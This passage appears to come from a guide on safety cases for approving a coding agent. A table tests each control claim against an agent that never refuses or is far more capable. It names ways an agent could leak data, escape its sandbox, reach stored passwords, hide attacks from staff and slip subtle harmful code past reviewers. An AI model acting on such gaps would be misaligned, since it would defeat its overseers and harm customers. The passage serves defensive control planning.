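Raftari proposes requiring named owners to sign the case and independently test the boundaries before work begins. A signature means little if the owner can't see what the agent is doing or can't stop it.

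The approver should then ask whether each claim would still be true if the model never refused anything, and whether it would still be true if the model were far more capable than tests have shown.

| Claim | If the model never refused | If it were far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent will decline to leak data" | Fails | Unknown, since skill doesn't determine willingness |
| "The agent can't break into the mirror" | Holds only if the tests weren't limited by refusals | Fails |
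| "The database password isn't in the sandbox" | Holds | Holds, but the agent might reach the place where it is stored |
| "No run can reach an outside address" | Holds if scripts tested it | May fail through an unknown flaw |
| "Staff will stop an attack in time" | May fail if alerts multiply | May fail if the attack is faster or better hidden |
| "Reviewers will catch harmful code" | May fail if there is more of it | Fails if the flaw is too subtle for them |

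The argument about the worst outcome can't rely on a claim that fails the first question. If a claim fails the second, it needs a backup protection, preferably one that also limits the loss, such as keeping passwords out of the mirror.

The claim about reviewers is the hardest to support in this way, because a hidden flaw that they approve can still reach every customer, even with gradual release. The approver could reasonably accept the agent for routine maintenance but not for changes to login, payment or encryption code.
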